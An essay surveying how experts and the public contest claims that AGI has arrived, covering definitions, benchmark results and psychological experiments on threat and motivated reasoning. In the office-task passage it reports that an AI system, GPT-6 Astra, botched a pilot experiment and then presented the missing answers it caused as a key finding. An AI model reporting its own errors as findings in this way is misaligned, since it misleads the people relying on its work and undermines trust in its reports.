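# How people and experts contest claims that AGI has been achieved: psychological and sociological accounts

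## What it means to say that AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task well and nothing else, as a chess engine does. For most of the term's history, AGI was a distant research goal. Since 2023, a growing number of executives and scholars have said that it exists, while others who use the same systems and read the same test results say it doesn't.

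Better information might not end the disagreement, because people who know language models well also disagree. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reports the views of three such people. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, held that AGI came years ago, with the first large language models. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term, had been working with Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first.

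### Where the term came from

Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Mark Gubrud coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, when he was a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Gubrud was writing about military technology, and he meant systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and can be used wherever industry or an army would otherwise need a human mind. Hardly anyone noticed the term. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with it and suggested it to Goertzel, who was preparing a book on machines that could handle many kinds of problem and had been considering "real AI" and "strong AI". In Goertzel's book, the term required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve new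 problems, but the book did not specify what degree was reasonable.

The term "AGI" implied a criticism of other AI research from the start. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted it because they thought projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as "a pejorative" for everyone with more limited aims.

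The meaning of AGI has since drifted in two directions. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell says that researchers dropped the physical part when robots kept struggling with door handles, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. That made the goal easier. Agüera y Arcas complains of a drift in the opposite direction, with many people now saying AGI when they mean superintelligence, consciousness or a soul.

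### Four kinds of definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known economic definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The test is paid work done largely without supervision, which is attractive because labour is what most people worry about. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", object that some abilities have no clear price, and that a system produces economic value only once someone deploys it, which law or custom may prevent however capable it is. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds that employers may replace people with machines because the machines are cheaper or easier to multiply, whether or not they think as well as a person. OpenAI has not always repeated its definition; Altman (2026),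 in *Our principles*, restates the company's AGI mission without defining AGI.

A second approach is to require cognitive breadth, meaning the ability to do almost all the mental tasks that people can do. Legg's informal version is an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", but this doesn't specify which things or which people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and co-workers, uses a well-educated adult as the standard and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence long used in psychological testing. It gives the result as a score, with 100% meaning AGI.

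In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) distinguish ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to machines and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the share of people the machine outperforms on each faculty. According to Kahn, the implied bar for AGI is the human median on all ten. A machine that fell below the median on any one faculty would not meet that bar, however well it did on the others.

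François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, rejects counting skills as a way to measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is only a product of intelligence, and that developers can reach any level of skill on a task they know in advance by building in knowledge or adding training data. A fair measure therefore has to control for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new problems differ from the old ones. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. Chollet also argues that general intelligence comes in degrees and is relative to some range of tasks, so on a strict reading of his view AGI has no arrival date. Aguilera Briones reports the sharpest criticism of Chollet's own ARC puzzles, which is that they may measure only a knack for that sort of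 puzzle.

The last kind of definition replaces the single threshold with a scale. Morris and colleagues rate a system's breadth (narrow or general) separately from its performance. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the higher levels as the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile, and better than every human. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the first level, "Emerging AGI".

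Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions of AGI on their scale. The definition used by Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig falls on the first level, Legg's on the second, and the OpenAI charter's on the fourth. Two people can therefore agree about what a machine can do and still use definitions of AGI that are three levels apart. However, Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count, or how many a system must manage before it is general.

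### One system under four definitions

Astra comes close to being a system that can prove hard theorems but often fails at routine office work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures for it as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of workplace automation.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models office tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. They graded the output as they would a colleague's. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch counts that as failure, because a person still has to find and repair the rest. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their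 output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong (2026) followed up in November with *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the employee standard.

On the economic definition, such a system is not AGI. Proving theorems is a tiny part of paid work, and AI's record on the rest is poor, though improving fast. The Remote Labor Index is a set of real freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, the best model in July 2026 produced work that a paying client would accept on 16.1% of them, up from 2.5% for the best model eight months earlier. The 16.1% figure predates Astra. Epoch's average is also slightly too low, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task once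 Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt.

The office failures are weaker evidence against cognitive breadth than they might seem. Astra's mistake about its own experiment does look like weak metacognition, and a system fails this standard if even one faculty is below the median. But Epoch compares systems with professional researchers or designers, while Burnell and colleagues compare them with ordinary adults, many of whom would presumably also botch a pilot experiment. Failing Epoch's tasks therefore doesn't place a system below the median adult. Only direct tests of each faculty could do that, and Burnell and colleagues say that good ones are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Cognitive breadth has therefore not been shown, but it hasn't been ruled out.

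If AGI is judged by how efficiently a system learns, the theorems and the office work are weak evidence, because both may rest on enormous training. Performance on unfamiliar problems is more relevant. In ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests, a player has to work out the goal and the rules of a strange environment without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software around a model during a test, which controls its memory, tools and number of attempts) and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. So a system that looks unimpressive as an office worker does very well here, although ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI. Astra learns quickly if only the time spent in the game counts as experience,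 but if its training data counts too, Bach's objection applies and its efficiency looks dismal.

On the graded scale, the system stands near the top in mathematics. Its general rating is "Competent AGI" if it matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, despite its failures on others. Otherwise it stays at "Emerging". *From AGI to ASI* (2026), written before Astra's release, uses the "Competent" bar as its definition of AGI and describes the models of the time as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

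### Claims and denials since 2023

The main public statements run as follows.

- March 2023: Microsoft researchers call GPT-4 "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.
- 2023: Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announce in an essay that AGI is already here.
- November 2023: Morris and colleagues answer that no public system has reached "Competent AGI".
- 2024: the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural".
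- January 2025: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes that the company is "now confident we know how to build AGI".
- October 2025: Hendrycks and co-workers give GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, an AGI score of 57%.
- February 2026: scholars argue in a comment in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence.
- March 2026: Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says "I think we've achieved AGI", in an interview that Kahn describes.
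- 3 September 2026: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomes journalists to "the AGI era", in remarks that Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, passes on.
- September 2026: Huang says that "AGI has arrived".
- 10 September 2026: the AGI Society replies that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.
- 17 September 2026: Goertzel and Bach tell Musser that today's machines still lack something essential.
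- November 2026: the writer Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, relates.

### Three disputes under one word

When people argue over a claim that AGI has arrived, they are often arguing simultaneously about what a system can do, what "AGI" means, and why the speaker is making the claim.

Tests can settle much of the argument over abilities if it is clear which system was tested. Around the time of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a stronger internal model produced the proof and that Astra then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society, writing while the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny, points out that an ability found in one system is not necessarily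 present in another.

More test results won't settle the argument over what AGI means. Aguilera Briones notes that critics of the Microsoft researchers' paper on GPT-4 largely agreed with them about what the model did but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an "illusion of consensus" in which people assume they share an idea of AGI because they all use the term. Some apparent contradictions disappear once someone states the definition. Huang made his March claim about his interviewer's proposed test of whether AI could build a billion-dollar company. In the same conversation, he put the odds of AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

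Critics turn to motives when they lose patience with the other two arguments. Siegler observes that nobody could ever agree on a definition, then calls AGI a marketing term and says Brockman was using it as one. Gopnik likewise denies that general intelligence exists and adds that AGI is "a very good marketing slogan". Both may be right about the marketing, but whether someone has something to sell doesn't determine whether their claims about AGI or minds are true.

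### What a motive shows

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If Huang gains from saying that AGI has arrived, he gains whether or not it has, so his gain is not evidence of what Astra can do. Aguilera Briones applies the same point to definitions, arguing that a criterion from an interested party "is not thereby false" but is less independent and therefore less suitable as a public standard.

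Motive matters when the listener has to rely on the speaker's word, because it affects how much likelier the speaker is to make a statement if it is true than if it is false. A listener might initially give a claim a 20% chance, or odds of one to four. An engineer with nothing at stake might affirm it 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. That ratio is eight, so the engineer's word should raise the odds to two to one, a probability of about 67%. An executive who profits from the claim might affirm it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false. That ratio is only 1.5, so the listener should move from 20% to about 27%. If a speaker would affirm the claim whether or not it were true, the listener has no reason to move from 20% in either direction. Speakers deserve more belief when they stand to lose by what they say. Until April 2026, OpenAI's agreements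 with Microsoft tied the two companies' rights to the arrival of AGI, so a formal declaration then would have carried different weight as evidence than a remark to journalists does now.

This applies less to evidence that outsiders can inspect. A computer-checked proof is equally reliable whether or not it comes from an interested party. Benchmark scores fall in between, because each score may be accurate but the company may have published only the ones that make its product look good.

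Critics have interests too. A researcher may have built a reputation on the limits of current methods or on a test that machines fail, and a professional may not like hearing that software now does the difficult part of the job. But people on each side may explain only the other side's belief by its interests. Doubters may then attribute executives' belief in AGI to money and their own doubt to the evidence, while believers say that they have simply used the tools and that doubters are protecting their pride. Both explanations assume an answer to whether AGI has arrived.

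Acceptance and denial of the claim that AGI has arrived should be explained by the same kinds of cause, a rule that sociologists of science call symmetry. For both sides, those causes include money, professional standing, feelings about what makes humans special, colleagues' opinions, and the evidence itself. The rule allows for the possibility that money influences one side more than the other, and it does not imply that both sides are equally right. Applying it means asking whether an executive who says AGI has arrived and a sceptic who denies it would each have accepted evidence of the same quality if it had pointed the other way.

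## Experiments on how news of AI progress changes views of human nature

People who doubt that AGI has arrived are often accused of no longer counting an ability as real intelligence once a machine has it. This tendency is known as the AI effect, and chess is the usual example. One proposed cause is human-uniqueness threat, the discomfort people feel at the thought that machines share abilities believed to set humans apart. If that is the cause, news of AI progress should make people think less of the abilities machines have just gained. Several groups of psychologists have tested close versions of this prediction, and their results only partly support it.

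### An article about AI and an article about trees

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran the best-known test at Stanford and published it in 2023. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they became curious while AlphaGo was beating the world's top Go players. People who discussed the news seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI could not yet do. Santoro and Monin drew on social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly by contrasting their own group with others. They suspected that people had begun to contrast humans with AI in this way, and might protect their sense of being special by changing their criteria for being human.

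The researchers chose 20 human attributes and expected people to see ten of them as shared with AI: doing computations, using language, implementing rules, forecasting, using logic, communicating, recognising faces, remembering things, sensing temperatures and detecting sounds. They expected people to see the other ten as distinctively human: having culture, beliefs, a sense of humour, desires, a personality and relationships, being moral, being spiritual, feeling happy and feeling love. In the first study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans higher on all 20, even the "shared" attributes, but the gap was small for those and large for the distinctive ones.

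In the second study, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes, such as morality and relationships, as more essential than those who read about trees did.

The article about trees is a weak comparison because it differs from the AI article in many ways besides the absence of AI progress. AI behaves a little like a person, and thinking about anything humanlike might bring human traits to mind. Santoro and Monin's third study tested whether such anthropomorphism explained the result. Their fourth addressed the possibility that participants had guessed the hypothesis and tried to confirm it. In the fifth, the researchers dropped the article and only mentioned that AI was advancing.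 Ratings of the distinctive attributes still rose, and Monin says this happened every time they brought up advances in AI. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

These checks leave open whether news of any impressive technology would have the same effect. An experiment in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* did compare AI with other science news. It randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in AI or three other scientific advances in matching fields, such as medicine. But it measured religious conviction, so it can't answer the question for Santoro and Monin's work.

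### What happened to logic and language

Santoro and Monin unfortunately named their result "the AI Effect", an older term for a different tendency. They had predicted that participants would also rate attributes shared with AI as less essential to being human, but participants didn't. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they wrote that people "only boosted" the traits they assumed AI could not yet emulate. Participants rated logic as equally essential whether they had read the article on AI or the one on trees.

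This result matters a good deal for the accusation that doubters downgrade whatever machines can do. If people did that, logic and language should have become less important to them, but these abilities fell only relative to love and morality, which rose. A person who sounds dismissive of machine reasoning might therefore have come to care more about something else without valuing logic any less. The question was also about being human, and an ability can matter more or less to that without counting more or less as intelligence.

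Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), a research group in Beijing, did find a downgrade. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* reports their three experiments on agency with 920 Chinese participants. In this literature, agency means the capacity to think and act, as opposed to experience, the capacity to feel. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

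The average was 4.65 in the high-agency group, 5.01 in the control group and 5.20 in the low-agency group. The gap between the high-agency and control groups is 0.46 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium.

Xu and colleagues think that Santoro and Monin missed the downgrade because of the items on their list. People have long accepted that machines can calculate and detect sounds, so those items may have started with low ratings that had little room to fall. This is plausible for simple abilities such as detecting sounds, but the list also included language, logic and communication.

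The scale probably explains the difference better than the list does, because people had to weigh humans against robots when using it. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT scores highly on planning might choose a rating closer to the robot end because planning now seems central to robots, without thinking it any less important in people. Even the high-agency group's average rating was above the midpoint of 4, so on average they still considered these abilities more essential for humans.

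### How much of the change comes from threat

Xu and colleagues also measured threat directly. In their second experiment, 350 people read either the high-agency or the low-agency text, then rated their agreement with statements such as that robots blur the boundary between humans and machines. Agreement averaged 5.10 out of 7 after the high-agency text and 4.09 after the low-agency text. The importance of agency fell from 5.27 to 4.85. The importance of experience stayed at about 6.1 or 6.2 in both groups, so here people did not respond by placing more weight on feelings, perhaps because both texts had already made them think about robots.

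In the statistical model, threat mediated only 0.08 of the 0.42-point drop, or about a fifth. The rest could have come from how people read the scale, or from an ordinary change of opinion about what robots do.

In the third experiment, 330 people read the same paragraph about advances in robots. Half then read that robots' behaviour is enough to establish humanlike agency, and half read that it isn't, because the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Those who read the first text felt more threatened and rated agency lower, at 4.63 against 4.84, a difference of roughly 0.23 standard deviations. The two texts resemble opposing sides in a debate about AGI, but Xu and colleagues asked participants what they thought of human beings, not whether the text had convinced them.

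### Seeing what ChatGPT can do

In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) showed people an AI's work rather than having them read about AI. They asked participants about their own agency and experience, and how far these capacities are uniquely human, before and after showing them responses from a language model. According to a summary of the same title by pilyoung, the 133 participants read scenarios in which ChatGPT answered difficult questions.

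Afterwards, participants rated their own minds more highly on both capacities but considered both less uniquely human. The higher self-ratings look defensive, but participants also conceded some human uniqueness, even in feeling, which Santoro and Monin's participants had given more weight. The two findings are compatible, since a trait such as memory can be essential to people without being exclusive to them. Still, someone who accepts that thinking is no longer uniquely human is closer to accepting an AGI claim. The before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of a cause, because answering the same questions twice can change people's answers.

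### The same work with a different author

Experiments on art and writing come closer to testing the accusation that people discount a machine's performance because a machine produced it. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found that people saw less creative value in art labelled as AI-made and reacted to it less emotionally. The difference was larger among people who believed that creativity is uniquely human.

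Millet and colleagues interpret this as people defending a shaken worldview. A less emotional explanation is that anyone who believes only humans can be creative should, to be consistent, rate a machine's picture low on creativity, whether or not the picture bothers them. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* notes that the reasons for the larger penalty remained unknown and that all the participants came from two Western countries.

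Researchers have found similar penalties for writing. In one of a series of sixteen online experiments, 1,342 Americans each read one of six poems by ChatGPT. The researchers told some of them that ChatGPT was the author and told the others that the author was "a poet". Those told it was ChatGPT rated the poem lower for quality, creativity and enjoyment. In another experiment, with 2,755 people and a mixture of poems and prose, the AI label reduced enjoyment but had no significant effect on the other two ratings. It reduced all three when 2,753 people read stories from a newer model.

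Perceived effort seems to account for much of this. In the experiment with the newer model's stories, the penalty disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much effort readers thought had gone into the writing. People may reasonably value a poem more if somebody struggled over it, as they might a hand-knitted jumper, without feeling any discomfort about machines. Another experiment offers some support for an explanation based on humanness, because the label lowered a story's ratings for creativity and enjoyment less if its characters were aliens. However, making the characters animals made little difference to the label's effect.

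People can like AI art more than human art when neither is labeled. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, showed 201 people a mix of human and AI images. The AI images averaged 59.2 for liking and the human images 47.3. Participants couldn't tell which were which, and were slightly more inclined to attribute the AI images to humans. But the more strongly they believed an image came from AI, the less they liked it.

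Grassini and Koivisto measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, so people may conclude that a machine made a picture because they dislike it, not the reverse. The subtitle of *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes the same pattern for art that people like: "When People Love AI-Generated Art, They Think a Human Made It". If people attribute good work to humans and bad work to machines, their experience will keep confirming their belief that machines do bad work.

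The strength of the preference also depends on how it is measured. Jacobs, in *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, found that people preferred human art more strongly when they had to choose between two works than when they rated each one numerically. People in public disputes about AGI usually have to make a similar choice, between yes and no, so these disputes might exaggerate a mild reluctance to accept that AGI has been achieved.

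Questions of taste, however, have no agreed right answers, so a label can matter much more there than in judging a computer-checked proof. Remarks like Goertzel's, that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark, are the most exposed to a label penalty. Nothing suggests that a label influenced Goertzel, who had worked with the system, but a blind comparison would test whether it did.

### Humanlike machines and less human people

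The experiments described so far concern people who see machines as unlike humans. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, studied what happens when people see the two as more similar. They argue that when a machine seems to understand and express emotions, people credit it with a humanlike mind. People then start to treat machines and humans as similar, and their opinions of the two converge. Because they still rate the machine's mind below a person's, their opinion of people falls. Kim and McGill call this assimilation-induced dehumanization.

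The mechanism comes from older research on social judgement. People who have just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trust politicians in general less, because they treat the example as typical of the group. An extreme example shifts judgements away from it instead. People rate themselves as less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan, because they use him as a standard rather than as an example of a typical person.

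In Kim and McGill's first study, participants who saw more social and emotional ability in AI-powered robots were more supportive of inconsiderate and inhumane treatment of employees. In the second, such participants ascribed less humanity to other people, but the effect reversed when the machine had abilities incompatible with being human. In the third, cognitive ability alone did not have the same effect, because people attributed less mind to a machine that had only cognitive ability.

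This bears on AGI because most definitions compare machines with people. If dealing with a friendly chatbot lowers someone's idea of what a person is, it also lowers their standard for "human level" and makes them more likely to accept a claim that AGI has been achieved. A system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove may have the opposite effect, by making people look for what is special about humans. Astra can have both effects, since it holds conversations and does research mathematics. Which effect is stronger may depend on what a person uses it for. This is an extrapolation, because Kim and McGill measured how people regard and treat other people and did not ask about human-level AI.

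### Whether the older results still hold

Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and the later experiments with ChatGPT used systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so the list of distinctively human attributes may already be out of date. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), 90% of users rated the chatbot they had talked to as at least somewhat intelligent, 78% rated it as empathetic and 75% as conscious. People who hold such views have fewer traits left to regard as distinctively human.

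*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 975 people, who rated AI systems low to moderate on agency and low on experience. People's ratings may differ partly because some have just talked to a chatbot, and partly because of how the AI is presented to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), participants watched short videos about language models. Videos that presented the models as companions increased belief in their mental capacities, while videos that presented them as machines or tools made no difference.

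Santoro and Monin wondered whether regular users would stop feeling threatened, which can't be tested by having people read a single article. Oxford Internet Institute's *The social effects of AI interaction* describes a much better suited design, a randomised trial that follows people over a longer period of using language models. Xu and colleagues' study comes closest to replicating Santoro and Monin's, but it used a different scale and different comparison texts, and it found the opposite result for shared abilities.

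### From human nature to AGI claims

None of these experiments measured whether participants accept a claim that AGI has arrived. Santoro and Monin's result could explain why people deny such a claim only if those who come to see love or morality as more essential to humanity also require it of an AGI. Some might, and Agüera y Arcas describes this when he complains that people now say AGI when they mean consciousness or a soul. But someone who uses the OpenAI charter's economic definition has no reason to require an AGI to be capable of love.

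Valuing distinctively human traits more could even make an AGI claim easier to accept. A person who has decided that relationships and morality are what matter most about being human loses little by admitting that a machine is generally intelligent. Santoro and Monin's data fit this explanation as well as they fit the one about denial, since their participants did not change their ratings of how essential logic is to being human.

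Experiments that use news of AI progress to make people feel threatened also give them evidence about what AI can do. The news may therefore make people more likely to accept AGI claims for good reasons and less likely to accept them for defensive ones. An experiment on AGI claims would have to keep the evidence the same and change only how threatening it feels.

One way to do this is to give every participant a test record for an unnamed AI system, covering the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Leaving out the developer's name keeps opinions about OpenAI or Google out of the answers. The researchers would then randomly vary three things:

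- **The introduction.** One version says that reasoning and learning have always set humans apart and that machines now share them. Another presents the system as a friendly companion, as in the videos that Chen and colleagues used. A plain version does neither. None of them adds any information about what the system can do.
- **The definition.** Half the participants receive a fixed criterion, which is that AGI must beat the median adult on all ten faculties. The other half use their own understanding of the term.
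- **The record.** Half see a system that passes on all ten faculties, and half see one that fails on two.

The main outcome would be each participant's rating, from 0 to 100, of how likely it is that the system is AGI. Participants would then write down anything else the system would need to do to count as AGI, and rate Santoro and Monin's 20 attributes. Those ratings would show whether people who put more weight on the distinctive traits become more or less willing to accept the claim.

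If the threatening introduction lowers acceptance only among people who use their own definition, threat is changing what they mean by AGI. If it also lowers acceptance of the passing system among people given the fixed criterion, they are resisting evidence that the system meets that criterion. The failing system tests for the opposite error, over-attribution, which means crediting a machine with more understanding than it has. People make this error if they accept the failing system under the fixed criterion because it seemed friendly.

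The experiment would need about 4,700 people, nearly as many as Santoro and Monin recruited for all five of their studies. This estimate assumes that the threatening introduction lowers acceptance by 0.2 standard deviations under one definition and not at all under the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 785 people for each of the six combinations of introduction and definition.

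## Experiments on how people judge unwelcome and convenient evidence

People may also resist or welcome a claim that AGI has arrived because of what it would mean for them. A translator may resist it because they don't want to lose work, while someone with shares in AI companies may want it to be true. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more or less strictly depending on whether its conclusion is welcome. Kunda (1990) contrasts it with reasoning that aims at accuracy, in which people use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate rather than those most likely to produce the answer they want. The classic experiments are about health, hiring and lawsuits, so they support only predictions about how people judge AGI claims.

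### Stricter scrutiny of bad news

Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment that the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. They gave participants a fake medical test and said it would detect a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

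Participants decided for themselves when the test was finished, and those with bad news waited longer. About half of them retested themselves, for instance by dipping the strip again, compared with about a fifth of those with good news. The participants with bad news also rated the test as less accurate. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one.

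If people judge AGI claims the same way, the translator and the shareholder will each ask more questions about the results they dislike. When they hear that GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, the shareholder will accept it, but the translator will ask about the harness and discover that the standard one gave a much lower score. When they hear that Astra fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks, the translator will accept the result, but the shareholder will ask who did the grading and whether clearer instructions would have helped.

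All of these are good questions. Ditto and Lopez's participants were also sensible to recheck a worrying result, and those who quickly accepted good news were arguably the careless ones. A sharp objection to an AGI claim is therefore a sign of motivated reasoning only if the same person would have let the same flaw pass in a result they liked.

*Science Denial Across the Political Divide* found that American liberals and conservatives were similarly motivated to deny scientific findings that conflicted with their attitudes. There is no general reason to expect such denial from only one side of a dispute.

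### Choosing the criterion after seeing who meets it

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) studied a subtler bias, which they called constructed criteria. They asked people to evaluate an applicant for police chief. The applicant was a man or a woman, and was either streetwise but poorly educated or well educated but inexperienced on the street. Participants rated the applicant's strengths, then how important each credential was for the job.

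The applicant's gender didn't affect how participants rated the applicant's strengths, but it did affect what they thought the job required. They considered education more important when the male applicant had it than when he lacked it, but they didn't adjust their criteria this way for the female applicant. When the job was professor of women's studies, participants favoured women. In a third experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

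Two people can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree in this way about whether it is AGI. If Astra proves theorems but botches office work, someone who would lose from AGI may decide that ordinary work was always the real test, while someone who would gain may decide that it was always mathematics. If Astra's abilities were reversed, we would expect both people to switch tests. This differs from moving the goalposts, which means replacing a stated criterion after it has been met. Someone who constructs a criterion may never have stated one before, and so may honestly feel consistent.

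Uhlmann later helped to run a much larger replication, which did not reproduce the original pattern. Men favoured the female applicant for police chief, especially when they had been made to feel objective. Only women showed the earlier bias against women, and that result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Attitudes may have changed in fifteen years, or participants may have guessed the study's purpose and tried not to look sexist. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict, which makes it difficult to use this research to explain a particular person's view of AGI.

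Committing to criteria in advance has held up better. In a large preregistered study, Charles Ebersole (2019) asked some participants which of two scientific methods was more valid before showing them research on home care and day care for children. Participants who hadn't committed to an answer rejected the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, but those who had committed did not. This is the best experimental support for writing down a test or threshold for AGI before the result is known. However, choosing between two research methods is much easier than anticipating everything that could be wrong with a test for AGI.

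### Being given a side

Randomly assigning people to one side of a dispute can change how they interpret the evidence. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and co-workers. One participant played a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony. They had half an hour to settle, with legal fees rising every five minutes. If they failed, the outcome was the $30,560 that a real judge had awarded on the same materials, a figure neither of them knew. Before negotiating, both guessed the award and could earn a small bonus for being close.

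*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports that 28% of pairs who learned their roles before reading the file failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned them afterwards. Both groups had the same conflict of interest by the time they negotiated, so the difference probably came from reading the file with a side already in mind.

An AGI version of this experiment could give the translator and the shareholder the same file of test results and pay them for correctly predicting how a neutral panel would vote on whether the system is AGI. The shareholder would probably predict more yes votes than the translator, even though both would lose money by being wrong. Giving them more test results might not narrow the gap. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that more background information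 made negotiators' views of fairness more self-serving, presumably because they had more information to choose from.

People who are biased in this way can still be sincere. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) found that affiliation with an interested party affected people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants gave similar answers in private and in public, which suggests that they believed what they said. An executive who announces AGI and a professional who denies it may therefore both mean what they say, even if both have something to gain.

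Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to remove it. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that people who had been warned expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating did work. In an experiment with 98 business students, nine of the 26 pairs without this instruction failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who received it. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award was $21,783 without the instruction and $4,676 with it. For AGI, this would mean asking believers for the best evidence that a system is not AGI, and doubters for the best evidence that it is.

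These samples were small. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first. But this main effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still counted the replication as a success because the pattern was in the same direction.

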